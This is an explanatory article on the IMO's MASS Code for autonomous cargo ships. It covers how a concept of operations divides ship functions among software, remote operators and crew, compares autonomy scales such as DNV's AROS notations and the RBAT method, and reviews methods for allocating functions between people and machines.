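# Modes of operation of autonomous ships: dividing ship functions between people, software and remote operators

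## Autonomous ships and the document that describes their operation

An autonomous ship is one on which software, or people working remotely, do some or all of the work that a crew on board would ordinarily do. The official term is maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines this as a ship which, "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". The Code comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for international shipping. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026.

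Anyone who wants a government to approve an autonomous ship under the Code starts by writing a concept of operations (ConOps), a document that describes the ship and how people and software will run it. Its core sets out, for each part of a voyage, what software does, what people do remotely, who supervises each task, and when this division of labour changes.

### What running a ship involves

A cargo ship at sea needs several kinds of work at once, day and night. Somebody plans the route and checks the ship's position against it. An officer keeps watch on the bridge, looking out of the windows, following the radar, listening to the radio, and altering course or speed when another ship comes too close. Engineers keep the main engine, generators and pumps running. In port, the crew handle the ropes that hold the ship to the quay. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Merchant Shipping Notice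 1868 Amendment 1*, a British government notice on crewing, lists navigational duties that include planning the passage, keeping the watch, handling the ship in all conditions, mooring it, and maintaining safety in port. IMO's *A 27 Resolution 1047*, a set of principles for deciding how small a crew may be, adds less visible jobs: engineering and radio watches, general surveillance of the ship, preventing damage to the sea, medical care, and keeping the accessible spaces clean to reduce the risk of fire.

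IMO acknowledges in the Code's preamble that it developed its existing rules assuming every ship would carry at least a minimum crew. Three conventions matter most here. SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, governs a ship's construction, equipment and much of its operation. COLREG sets the rules for preventing collisions at sea. STCW sets the requirements for how seafarers train, qualify and keep watch.

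The assumption that a ship has a crew is often unstated and becomes apparent only when the crew is removed. For example, when a smoke detector goes off in a storeroom on an ordinary ship, a crew member walks down to see whether there is a fire, and where. With nobody aboard, designers have to provide another way to get that information. The Code's chapters on individual functions, in the addendum to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, call for one means of detecting a fire and an independent means of confirming it, a way to locate the seat of the fire, and ways to track the smoke and the temperature in neighbouring spaces. Operators also need to be able to switch each active fire protection measure on and off from a control station.

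The same chapters also cover the needs of people who board a ship designed to run without a crew. A visitor needs a warning before an extinguishing system discharges. A technician servicing a pump needs to know that neither software nor a colleague ashore can start it. Ships must also help people in distress, so the rescue equipment has to be safe to use with no crew present, and survivors who get aboard need a way to talk to the people operating the ship.

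Between 2018 and 2021, the Maritime Safety Committee reviewed IMO's existing instruments to see how they might apply to ships with varying degrees of automation. According to the Japan Ship Technology Research Association (JSTRA, 2026), the committee gave high priority to SOLAS, COLREG and STCW, along with the conventions on load lines, search and rescue, and tonnage measurement. The MASS Code that followed supplements these instruments, covering autonomous and remote operation only where they do not already cover it adequately.

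### What makes a ship a MASS

Ships have long used automation such as autopilots that hold a heading, and many engine rooms run unattended at night. IMO states in the preamble that enhanced automation does not in itself qualify a ship as a MASS. A MASS is distinguished by autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the onboard crew would otherwise perform. "Autonomous" has the fairly narrow meaning here that the makers have designed and verified the equipment to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention.

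This distinction is hard to apply literally, because an autopilot works out rudder movements without help, a job a helmsman used to do. The clause on scope settles most such cases. The Code applies only where the ship's government considers compliance with the other rules "impracticable or insufficient", and SOLAS already provides for autopilots. Software that decides when and how to give way to another ship is different, because the collision regulations were written with a human watchkeeper in mind. The test leaves room for judgement, so two governments could presumably classify the same ship differently.

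The provisions apply to each autonomous or remotely operated function even where people on board handle the others, so a ship with a full crew can be a MASS because of a single system. Previously, IMO sorted whole ships into four degrees of autonomy.

In a ConOps, a *function* is a task or group of tasks, duties and responsibilities necessary for operating the ship, such as collision avoidance or mooring. Performing a function involves acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. IMO calls each of these steps a *control action*. An *agent* is a human or a piece of software that performs or supervises control actions.

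A *remote operations centre* (ROC) is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. It is usually an office ashore, though the definition requires only that it be away from the ship. The qualified people who do this work are called *remote operators*.

Every MASS has a *master* who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode. Software can be an agent, but the master must be human. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one is responsible at any given time. The *Administration* is the government of the state whose flag the ship flies. It approves the ship and bases its assessment on the ConOps at every step.

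### The list in paragraph 8.6

Paragraphs 8.6.1 and 8.6.2 of the Code set out the requirements for describing who does what. They are based on the *mode of operation*, the condition under which the ship's functions run, whether autonomously or remotely, and with or without persons on board. The mode may change between *voyage phases*, which are parts of the voyage marked off by a change in surroundings or by the start or end of an operation. Leaving the berth, following a coast and crossing open sea could each be a phase.

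Under paragraph 8.6.1, the ConOps has to describe the procedures and criteria for changing from one mode to another. The procedures set out how to make the change, and the criteria set out when, for instance on reaching a certain position or when visibility falls below a set distance.

Paragraph 8.6.2 is about the modes themselves. For each one, IMO asks the writers to identify:

- which functions run autonomously and which ones people operate remotely;
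- how the arrangement divides those functions among agents, human or software;
- how agents supervise the functions, and which agents do so;
- where the agents are, on board or remote;
- which other systems, and which other personnel, take part in performing the control action.

Suppose a small container ship is crossing open water with nobody on its bridge. Software on board performs collision avoidance autonomously, while a remote operator supervises on screens in a centre ashore. The other systems include the radar, the cameras and the satellite link, and the other personnel might include a technician on call to restore the link if it fails. Nearer the coast, traffic thickens and the remote operator takes over the steering. The function and equipment stay the same, but the performing agent changes from the software to the remote operator, and control moves from the ship to the shore.

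A partial description can mislead because its items depend on one another. For example, an officer who can look out of the window can still supervise if the communication link fails, but an officer who sees only camera images cannot, so the description should also cover the link. IMO leaves these details to the people who design and operate the ship. The Code is goal-based: its drafters mostly specified what a ship has to achieve and left the technical means open.

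### What else goes into a ConOps

Annex 2 of the Code contains an eight-part template for the whole document, though an Administration may accept a different layout. The first part identifies the approval step this version is for and summarises what has changed since the last version and why. The template then covers the ship's purpose and its autonomous or remote functions, followed by the technical particulars: dimensions, speed, manoeuvrability, cargo, propulsion, energy storage, and the systems behind each function.

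The fourth part is the operational envelope, the capabilities and limits within which the ship as a whole may operate. The description of modes belongs here, alongside the limits on their use. IMO suggests setting limits for wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, current, areas with adequate communications, and traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. The fifth part covers predefined fallback states for a ship that cannot stay inside its envelope, and contingency plans for when it cannot maintain those states either.

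Part six describes the equipment, number and location of any remote operations centres, their back-up arrangements, and the conditions for passing control between them. Part seven gives the minimum crewing levels on board and ashore, and lists which tasks the designers have automated and which they leave to the crew or to remote operators. The last part lists the applicable rules and any departures from them, and justifies each departure on the basis of a risk assessment.

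The parts of this layout overlap a good deal. Part four describes the division of labour as modes, part six describes it as the work of the remote centre, and part seven describes it as tasks and crew numbers. A writer who changes the supervisor of one function in the table of modes may therefore also have to change the crewing level in part seven. Comparing the three parts is a reasonable way for a reviewer to look for weak spots.

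The concept of operations (ConOps) remains in use after approval. The operating company has to re-evaluate it when hardware, software, operations or management change, on the ship or at the remote centre. In an example from IMO, a centre's operators have approval to control one ship, and the company then adds a second. The assumptions behind the original approval may need review, even though nothing on the first ship has changed. Nobody should use software for purposes the ConOps does not cover.

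### Which ships the Code covers, and when it may become binding

The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS and their remote operations centres. In practice, these are cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships or other government ships on non-commercial service.

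The Code is not yet mandatory. In its announcement of the adoption, IMO (2026) presents this as a chance for member states to test the Code before it becomes binding. SOLAS and the other mandatory conventions still apply to these ships. If an Administration accepts an autonomous or remote arrangement in place of something SOLAS requires, it must record the exemption or equivalent on the ship's SOLAS certificates.

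The testing is to take place in an experience-building phase, when governments and companies report how the Code works on real ships and IMO uses the reports to revise it. IMO has taken this approach before, with ballast water and underwater noise. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, written for the industry body Shipping Australia, expects the work to consist of collecting data, analysing them, and drafting amendments. Shahbakhsh worries most that the evidence will come from narrow, promotional trials in highly controlled conditions and create false confidence. The article proposes that operators report near misses and failed transfers of control as well as successes, and record the mode in use, the time spent in each mode, who was on board, and where the master was. This seems right, because rule-makers can learn little from a report of a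 safe voyage if they don't know whether software or a remote operator was steering at the time.

As of 5 December 2026, no framework for the phase exists. According to the main text of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, the committee agreed in May 2026 to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time before discussing how to organise it. The committee invited proposals for its next session and provisionally assigned a new working group to develop the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. South Korea had already proposed three stages modelled on the ballast water exercise, Japan a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea strict deadlines. The committee will not meet again until 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

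After that, IMO plans to develop a mandatory code in 2028, drawing on the reports and on a review by its specialist sub-committees. It also plans to consider a new SOLAS chapter that would make the code binding. It expects to adopt the code by 1 July 2030, so that it enters into force on 1 January 2032. Even if the framework is ready in December, there will be little more than a year of organised reporting before drafting is due to begin.

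Several delegations told the committee in May that the timetable looked unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. According to IMO, the working group conceded that entry into force in 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and said it might have to revisit the date. Earlier targets have already slipped. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, May 2022) reported a plan to adopt the non-mandatory code in the second half of 2024 and bring the mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028. Adoption of the non-mandatory code slipped by well over a year, and the mandatory code's entry into force has moved back four years, so 2032 is better read as the earliest date than as the likely one.

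## From one degree of autonomy per ship to a mode for each function

Describing autonomy function by function is a fairly recent practice at IMO. When its Maritime Safety Committee reviewed the existing rules between 2018 and 2021, it sorted whole ships into four degrees of autonomy:

- Degree one is a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate it, and some operations may run unsupervised at times while the seafarers stand ready to take control.
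- Degree two is a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board who can take over.
- Degree three is a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers on board.
- Degree four is a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

In its review, the committee wanted to find the rules that would stop making sense if, for example, nobody was on board to carry them out. These broad degrees were adequate for that, but they are much less useful for describing how a particular ship will run.

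### One voyage, several degrees

On the small container ship described earlier, software steers in open water and a remote operator steers in the fairway, the marked channel leading to the port. Nobody is on board until the harbour entrance, where a mooring team boards to handle the ropes. Engineers ashore run the machinery throughout.

| Part of the voyage | Steering | Machinery | People on board | Degree, judged by the steering |
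|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | Software, with a remote operator watching | Engineers ashore | None | Four |
| Fairway | Remote operator | Engineers ashore | None | Three |
| Berth | Remote operator | Engineers ashore | Mooring team | Two |

No single degree fits this voyage. IMO noted during the review that a ship could operate at more than one degree during one voyage. Assigning a degree to each part of the voyage does not fully solve the problem, because in open water the steering is at degree four and the machinery is at degree three at the same time.

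A ship is also hard to classify when a remote operator supervises its software. The software makes the decisions, which suggests degree four, but the operator ashore can take control, which suggests degree three. Degree four doesn't specify whether anyone is on board, either. Kim and Park (2023), in *A Fundamental Study on Mode of Operation for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship(MASS)*, report that companies and research institutes developing the technology found the four degrees too ambiguous to tell ships apart.

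Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect ships against them, had meanwhile published their own scales. Consultants at one society, DNV GL (now DNV), compared several of these for the EU's European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) in *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020). Lloyd's Register had seven levels. Bureau Veritas had five degrees of automation, plus separate scales for how closely people on board or ashore attend to the controls. DNV GL had five levels but applied them to functions, so one ship could have different levels for different functions.

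The consultants also found that established standards in nuclear power and aviation mostly do without such levels. Those standards give guidance on what to automate, based on what people and machines can each do. Critics argue that levels leave out the complexity of the surroundings and so predict performance badly. Defenders reply that levels help designers explain their choices. EMSA's framework drops the levels and describes the roles of people and software in each function.

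### SINTEF's three factors

Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, doubted that any one scale could serve every purpose. An earlier survey had counted 14 such scales. In a paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018), he proposed describing ship autonomy by operational complexity, degree of automation and operator presence.

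Operational complexity matters because even a system with an easy job can work independently. A thermostat, for example, is arguably fully autonomous because it keeps a room at the right temperature without help. For a ship, Rødseth considers all the situations it should be able to handle, including traffic, weather and foreseeable equipment failures. He divides them into those that the automation normally controls and those that only a human operator can handle.

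His degree of automation depends on whether someone has to be at the controls:

- DA0, operator controlled: a person is at the controls and aware of the situation at all times.
- DA1, automatic: a function such as automatic berthing runs by itself, and the operator judges how long it is safe to be away.
- DA2, partial autonomy: the software is more capable, but nobody has defined its limits, so the operator still has to judge.
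- DA3, constrained autonomy: the software has defined limits and alerts the operator in time to act.
- DA4, fully autonomous: nobody needs to be at the controls.

Constrained autonomy requires that the operator can always respond in time. Let T be the longest time the operator may take to respond, and let L(s) be how long the ship can safely remain in situation s if the operator does nothing. L(s) must be greater than T for every situation s that needs a human and that the ship could enter from its present one. For example, if the operator has five minutes to get back to the controls, the ship must be able to stay safe without help for more than five minutes in each of these situations.

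Rødseth concludes that partial autonomy will generally save no more crew than DA1. This follows from the definitions, since an operator who can't know when the software will need help has to stay close by. He also expects constrained autonomy to ease some of the problems people have supervising machines, but says he and his team had not studied this.

A short code describes operator presence. L stands for people on the ship and R for people elsewhere, each followed by a number: 0 for nobody, 1 for someone on call, 2 for someone available at the controls, and 3 for someone actively in control. An asterisk marks who is in charge. In open water, the steering of the container ship could be DA3 with L0R2\*, meaning that nobody is on board and a remote operator is available and in charge. In the fairway, the presence code becomes L0R3\* because the remote operator is actively in control.

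Each function can have its own code, which deals with the machinery problem, but applying the codes takes some judgement. Rødseth's example is an ordinary ship whose engine room is unattended for part of the day while the bridge, represented by R, monitors it. He codes this as L1R3\* in his text, which puts the bridge in charge, but as L1\*R2 in his table, which puts the engineer on call in charge.

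Paragraph 8.6.2 of the MASS Code calls for similar information in words, including who performs each function, who supervises it and where they are. It has no equivalent of the numbers, so a careful ConOps should also state whether a remote supervisor is at the screen or on call, which a writer could otherwise leave out.

### How "mode of operation" entered the Code

IMO began drafting the Code in 2022. According to Kim and Park, the term "mode of operation" first came up in the correspondence group, where governments and industry bodies work on a text between meetings. IMO's joint working group on autonomous ships was due to discuss it in April 2023. Kim and Park favoured the idea because nobody yet knew what equipment autonomous ships would carry. This made it hard to grade ships by their equipment, while the ways ships operate were already familiar.

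They took their model from an offshore industry document, the International Marine Contractors Association's *Guidance on Operational Activity Planning*. It mainly covers vessels that use thrusters to hold their position, for instance beside an oil platform. In the guidance, a mode is a way of setting up the vessel's equipment. The "critical activity mode" keeps the vessel in place most reliably. In a "task appropriate mode", the crew accept that a single failure could let the vessel drift somewhat, because they would have time to stop work safely. Separate guidelines for each activity and location set limits on weather and equipment, with four coloured statuses from green (carry on) to red (stop at once).

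Kim and Park suggested using the critical mode for arrival and departure, and the task appropriate mode for ocean passages. They admitted that including every relevant factor in such a table would make it awkward to use. IMO did not adopt these modes, and the modes in the Code describe who operates the ship and from where. However, the Code does have a counterpart to the offshore practice of writing down a mode together with its limits, because its operational envelope includes both.

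By February 2024 the draft's list of definitions had an entry for modes of operation. The International Association of Classification Societies commented on the list in *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024). The draft principles on the master already used the term, calling for a responsible human master "regardless of mode of operation".

### DNV's AROS notations

DNV released its class notations for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) in December 2024. They took effect on 1 January 2025, giving shipowners a scheme they could use while IMO was still drafting. A class notation is a short code showing that a ship meets an additional set of a classification society's rules. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* covers four functional areas: navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Control may be on board, off the ship or both (hybrid).

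For each area there are four categories of human involvement, which DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains as follows:

| Category | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Remote control | People, working away from the ship |
| Decision support | An operator, who may accept or ignore the system's advice |
| Supervised autonomy | The system, without waiting for approval; an operator sees its intentions in real time and can stop or override it |
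| Full autonomy | The system; an operator steps in only in exceptional circumstances |

A ship can have different categories for different areas, and more than one for the same area. DNV's example is a ship with the notations AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) and AROS-ENG(RC,HC). Its navigation has decision support (DS) in some parts of the voyage and supervised autonomy (SA) in others. Its machinery is under remote control (RC). Hybrid control (HC) means that both the crew on board and remote operators can operate the ship.

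DNV's notation is far more informative than a single degree of autonomy, but it doesn't show in which parts of the voyage the navigation software makes its own decisions, or who is watching when it does. It records what DNV has checked, and the ConOps has to supply the rest. The categories also overlap with the locations, because remote control is by definition control from off the ship.

DNV calls its four categories "modes of operation", a term that IMO uses more broadly. In DNV's sense, "supervised autonomy" fully specifies the mode of the navigation function. Under the Code, the description of a mode also has to identify the agents, their locations, and the other systems and personnel involved.

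On the container ship, one mode in IMO's sense, which the company might call "open-water mode", contains two of DNV's modes, supervised autonomy for navigation and remote control for engineering. If supervision of the steering passes from a remote operations centre to a colleague on board, DNV's category stays the same, but the description under paragraph 8.6.2 changes because a different agent in a different place is supervising. A company that applies for both DNV's notation and approval under the Code would benefit from stating which sense of "mode" it means each time it uses the word.

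### The mode of a ship and the mode of a function

IMO's usage is not entirely settled. Paragraph 8.6.1 of the Code refers to "the mode of operation of a MASS", as if the ship had one mode at a time. Paragraph 16.4, on navigation, allows individual sub-functions to have different modes. In the form for the ship's record, the table for each voyage phase lists each function with numbered modes under it.

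The table has two possible readings. "Mode 2" could be a state of the whole ship, with the second line under each function showing what that function does in that state. Or each function could have its own mode 2, independent of the others. Four functions with three modes each would then give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and somebody would have to work out which are safe.

Most of the evidence suggests that a mode is a state of the ship. IMO wants the same mode identifiers used throughout the record and the document that sets minimum crew numbers to address each mode. A crew number makes little sense for a single function. The definition of a mode also includes whether persons are on board, which describes the ship as a whole. Paragraph 16.4 fits this reading if it means only that one sub-function may be autonomous and another remotely operated within one mode of the ship.

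The safest course is probably to define a few named modes for the ship and specify how every function runs in each mode. The company can then assess every arrangement it intends to use and rule out the others.

The definition also omits work that people on board do by hand, such as the mooring team's, and mentions only autonomous and remote operation. This is presumably because the Code covers only those two kinds of function. A ConOps that left out the manual work would still be hard to follow, because the remote operator has to know when the mooring team is aboard and what it is doing. Manual functions are therefore worth a line in the table too.

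### Breaking down a voyage

Filling in such a table requires a list of phases and functions. EMSA's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for the agency, provides a method for drawing one up. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) divides the method into five parts. The first describes the use of automation, preferably while the designers are writing the ConOps, and the other four analyse and control risk.

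It starts with the ship's mission and works downwards. Kvinnesland and colleagues use the example of a ship arriving in port:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Mission | Carrying cargo between two ports safely and on schedule |
| Mission phase | Arriving at the second port |
| Operation | Docking |
| Control function | Manoeuvring |
| Control actions | Adjusting speed; adjusting heading |

A mission phase in RBAT is what IMO calls a voyage phase. The two definitions are nearly identical, and IACS's comments show that the draft Code still used "mission phase" in early 2024. RBAT's predefined phases are arrival, port activities, departure and transit. Transit includes three operations: navigating along a coast, on the open ocean and on inland waterways.

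The phases in RBAT also include emergencies, which can happen anywhere, and inspection, maintenance and repair. This stretches the idea of a phase, but it is useful because a writer who considers only the stages of a normal trip could easily forget to say who fights a fire or responds to a lost communication link.

EMSA's 2020 framework lists 26 top-level functions, including navigation, mooring, bilge pumping, medical incidents and accommodation. The analyst divides each into lower-level functions by asking how the ship carries it out, then checks that each lower function belongs there by asking why the ship needs the lower one. Mooring, for example, requires someone or something to pass the ropes ashore, tighten them and check them as the tide rises.

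Supporting functions are easy to overlook, but losing them can be critical. A power cut at a remote centre, for instance, could stop the monitoring of many functions at once. The framework therefore lists auxiliary functions and integrated monitoring separately, although lubrication could count as part of propulsion, and monitoring as part of whatever people are monitoring.

The same function often serves several operations. A ship needs to stay stable while loading cargo, while crossing the ocean and after a collision. The consultants tried putting all the phases, operations and functions into one tree, but found it too large and repetitive. They instead listed operations and functions separately, with a grid showing which functions each operation needs. The same approach suits a ConOps, because the writer can describe a function once and record only what differs between phases.

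### The four parts of navigation

For navigation, the Code already provides a breakdown into four sub-functions. IMO sets requirements for each:

- Voyage planning: the master approves the plan, and any change to it, before the system uses it.
- Situational awareness: the system continuously monitors the information needed for safe navigation, analyses it and predicts what will happen next.
- Collision and grounding avoidance: action is timely, follows the collision regulations and does not create another intolerable risk.
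- Route execution and monitoring: the ship stays within set distances of its route, and the system alerts the master if it needs to depart from the plan.

How a designer divides the work affects which rules apply. A ship has to meet the requirements for a sub-function only if that sub-function is to be autonomous or remotely operated. If software drafts the voyage plan and officers on the bridge do everything else, only the requirements for voyage planning apply.

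The sub-functions in the list overlap. For example, avoiding a collision depends on detecting the other ship, which is part of situational awareness. A writer has to choose one heading for the detection of other ships and use it consistently. Otherwise the same radar could appear twice in the table, with two different supervisors.

### Collision avoidance as control actions

Suppose the container ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). A freighter to the north-east is heading west at the same speed. Each is three nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so both will reach it in 15 minutes. The freighter is on the container ship's starboard (right) side, so under the collision regulations the container ship has to keep out of the way.

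Avoiding the freighter takes all four kinds of control action:

| Kind of control action | What it involves here | Performing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detect the freighter by radar and camera; receive its course and speed by radio | Software |
| Analysing information | Identify the type of vessel; calculate when the tracks will cross; establish who gives way | Software |
| Deciding | Select a turn to starboard, after checking the water depth and other traffic on the new heading | Remote operator |
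| Carrying out the decision | Move the rudder; hold the new heading; return to the route once clear | Software |

In this arrangement the software advises and a person decides, which corresponds to DNV's decision support category. If the software also decides while the remote operator watches, only one cell of the last column changes, but the category becomes supervised autonomy. A ConOps that lists only "collision avoidance: software and remote operator" would fit both arrangements.

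The breakdown also helps to locate failures. A camera may miss a small wooden boat, or the software may detect the boat and wrongly predict that it will give way. Better cameras would help only with the first failure. A remote operator who sees only the software's output has little chance of catching a missed boat, because it does not appear on the screen.

The 2024 draft defined a control action as the acquisition of information, its analysis, decision-making "or" implementation. IACS wanted "and" because it considered all these steps together to be one control action, but IMO kept "or" in the adopted Code. Each step is therefore a separate control action and can have its own agent, as in the table. Under IACS's wording, the whole encounter with the freighter would be a single control action, shared between the software and the remote operator.

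The four kinds do not always occur in sequence. While the ship is turning, the radar keeps tracking the freighter, and a change in the freighter's course may call for a new decision. EMSA's framework therefore advises against forcing every function into a fixed sequence. It also advises against listing only the final physical action, which is easy to do because that part is the most visible. The docking example above lists only physical actions, adjusting speed and heading. A fuller version would include measuring the distance to the quay and deciding when to slow down.

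To keep descriptions consistent, RBAT lists verbs for each kind of control action, such as "detect" for acquiring information, "predict" for analysing it and "select" for deciding. The list is helpful but should be used with judgement. It puts "calculate" under analysis but "compute" under implementation. It also puts "approve" under implementation, even though a remote operator who approves a turn is making a decision.

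### How fine the breakdown should be

Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend dividing ship functions until only one agent, human or software, is responsible for performing each control action. If that would be too detailed, they recommend naming the agent that makes the decision.

Dividing functions too coarsely hides where work passes between people and software. The label "Navigation: autonomous, supervised from shore" doesn't show that a remote operator has to approve every change to the voyage plan. Coarse division also distorts the risk assessment. In RBAT, a function that the analyst has not divided takes on the risk level of its most critical part, so a harmless task such as recording the ship's position would get the same risk level as avoiding a collision. The designers then can't tell which part needs extra protection.

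A table can also be too detailed. With 26 top-level functions, four kinds of control action, four ordinary phases and three modes, a complete table would have 26 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,248 lines, and more if any function were subdivided. Most lines would repeat others, and a reviewer could easily miss the few that mattered. Kvinnesland and colleagues likewise warn against analysing every combination of function, operation and phase.

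EMSA's framework points out that a very fine breakdown also begins to resemble an equipment design. This is a problem early in a project, when the company may not have chosen its suppliers. Later, a minor software update could make part of the ConOps outdated.

A detailed breakdown of functions can also obscure how much one person has to do. A remote operator may have to watch for traffic, talk to the port and check the engine alarms within a few minutes, yet each job looks manageable on its own line of a table. RBAT uses the word "task" only for what people do and allows one task to span several functions, so it helps to read the finished table by person as well as by function.

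RBAT's rule is about who performs an action, but a ConOps under the Code also has to cover supervision, location and changes of mode. It is reasonable to extend the rule by dividing a function whenever its parts differ in who performs them, who supervises them, where this is done or when the mode changes, and otherwise leaving it whole. On the container ship, collision avoidance needs separate lines for analysis and decision if software does one and a remote operator does the other. Bilge pumping can stay on one line if the same software runs it from port to port under the same engineer.

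IMO describes the ConOps as a high-level document, so it doesn't have to contain all of the detail. Control actions belong in the task allocation summary, a separate approval document that should be detailed enough for the Administration to judge the workload of the people involved. The ConOps can give one line to collision avoidance in open water, while the summary shows who or what detects the freighter, works out the risk, chooses the turn and moves the rudder.

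## Choosing a human or software to perform each function

After dividing the ship's functions into control actions, the designer must choose an agent, human or software, to perform each one. IMO leaves this choice to the designer but cautions that running a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so the people responsible must always be ready to take over. The best-known methods for choosing come from aviation research.

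### Fitts's list

Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, considered how to divide the work of air traffic control between people and machines. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the report, and its list of what each does better now bears his name. It has 11 entries:

| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
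| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Calculating and reasoning deductively |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

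Under a literal reading, the list means that a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Several entries are out of date. For example, software can now recognise patterns in camera images. The comparison also depends on where the person is. An officer on the bridge may notice a faint light that a camera misses, but a remote operator sees only what the camera sends and so lacks that advantage over the software.

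### A level of automation for each kind of action

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a more detailed method in 2000. It uses the same four kinds of control action as the MASS Code, and the designer sets a level of automation for each one separately. For decisions, their scale has ten levels, including these:

- Level 1: the computer offers no help.
- Level 4: it suggests one option.
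- Level 5: it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: it gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
- Level 7: it acts, then informs the person.
- Level 10: it decides everything and ignores the person.

Suppose the container ship's software proposes a turn to avoid the freighter, and the remote operator is too busy to answer. At level 5 the ship stays on its collision course, and at level 6 it turns. A ConOps that specifies only that the operator "can intervene" leaves open what happens when the operator does nothing.

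Parasuraman and his co-authors advise designers to check how a proposed set of levels would affect people, including their workload, their awareness of the situation, whether they trust the machine too readily, and whether they lose skills they no longer practise. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Where the risk is high, Parasuraman's team is more cautious about automating decisions than about automating the collection and analysis of information. For the container ship, this suggests high levels for detecting and tracking other ships, and a medium level for choosing the turn.

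### The objection to swapping one agent for another

Both methods can give the impression that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing anything else. Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked this idea in 2002, arguing that automation changes people's remaining work and creates new work, such as setting up the machine, checking it and working out why it did something unexpected. In their view, designers should worry less about who does what and more about how people and machines will work together.

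Rizvanolli and John (2025), in *Next Generation Maritime Workforce Planning*, used a program that breaks a ship's work into tasks, each with a duration and required qualifications, and schedules them within the rules on rest. They applied it to a 100-metre container ship with a crew of 11, including four deck officers, and modelled moving the whole navigational watch to a remote operations centre.

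| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Officers in the remote centre | 0 | 3 |
| Deck officers on board | 4 | 2 |
| Engine officers | 2 | 2 |
| Deck ratings | 4 | 4 |
| Cook | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The master and the second officer had much less to do, but they stayed on board because somebody still had to oversee the pilot's boarding and supervise manoeuvres. The calculation leaves out some of the new work, such as maintaining the remote control equipment. It also covers a single ship with its own centre, whereas a centre serving several ships could share its officers among them. The result is good evidence that tasks are hard to remove completely, but not that remote operation always needs more people.

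Rizvanolli and John point out that a list of tasks can also miss the loss of crew members who are available on board for unexpected jobs at no extra cost. A remote centre, by contrast, has to schedule its staff in advance. The jobs that remain for people may also be harder. Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues that people may intervene less often, but in cases that are more complex, urgent and consequential.

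Defenders of the older methods have several replies. HFES, the professional society for human factors specialists, describes allocation as less of an either/or choice than its critics suggest, since people usually perform their functions best with machine help in sensing, processing and displaying information. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* defends the list as meeting six criteria for a good scientific theory, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. However, a sound theory of what people and machines do well can still be a poor guide to dividing up a job. The 2000 model is easier to defend because its main test of an allocation is the effect on people.

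Despite this objection, a choice is still necessary because the Code requires a named agent for each function. A sensible approach is to draft the allocation using Fitts's list or the four-part model, then check whether each person's remaining tasks together make a workable job.

### Three functions with different answers

On the container ship, these methods might produce the following allocation:

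| Function | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout and collision avoidance | Software | Software | Remote operator approves | Software |
| Engine monitoring | Software | Software; an engineer for unfamiliar faults | Software for standard responses; an engineer for the rest | Software switches equipment; people make repairs |
| Mooring | Mooring team | Mooring team | Mooring team | Mooring team |

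Software is suited to lookout in some ways, because it doesn't tire and can track dozens of ships at once. Deciding what to do about those ships is hard for software, because the collision regulations rely heavily on judgement.

Engine monitoring is the easiest of the three to automate because it is repetitive, involves hundreds of readings, and has many standard responses, such as starting a spare pump when the main one fails. IMO expects machinery to tolerate the loss of the communication link, so software that protects the engine should be able to work without the shore. Repair is harder to automate. Rizvanolli and John report more than 3,500 scheduled maintenance tasks a year on a single cruise ship. A small container ship would have far fewer, but software can't do physical work such as replacing a leaking pipe. *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective*, a thesis on operation and maintenance,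 treats increased automation and unmanned operation as separate matters. For example, a company can automate monitoring and still need engineers on board to make repairs.

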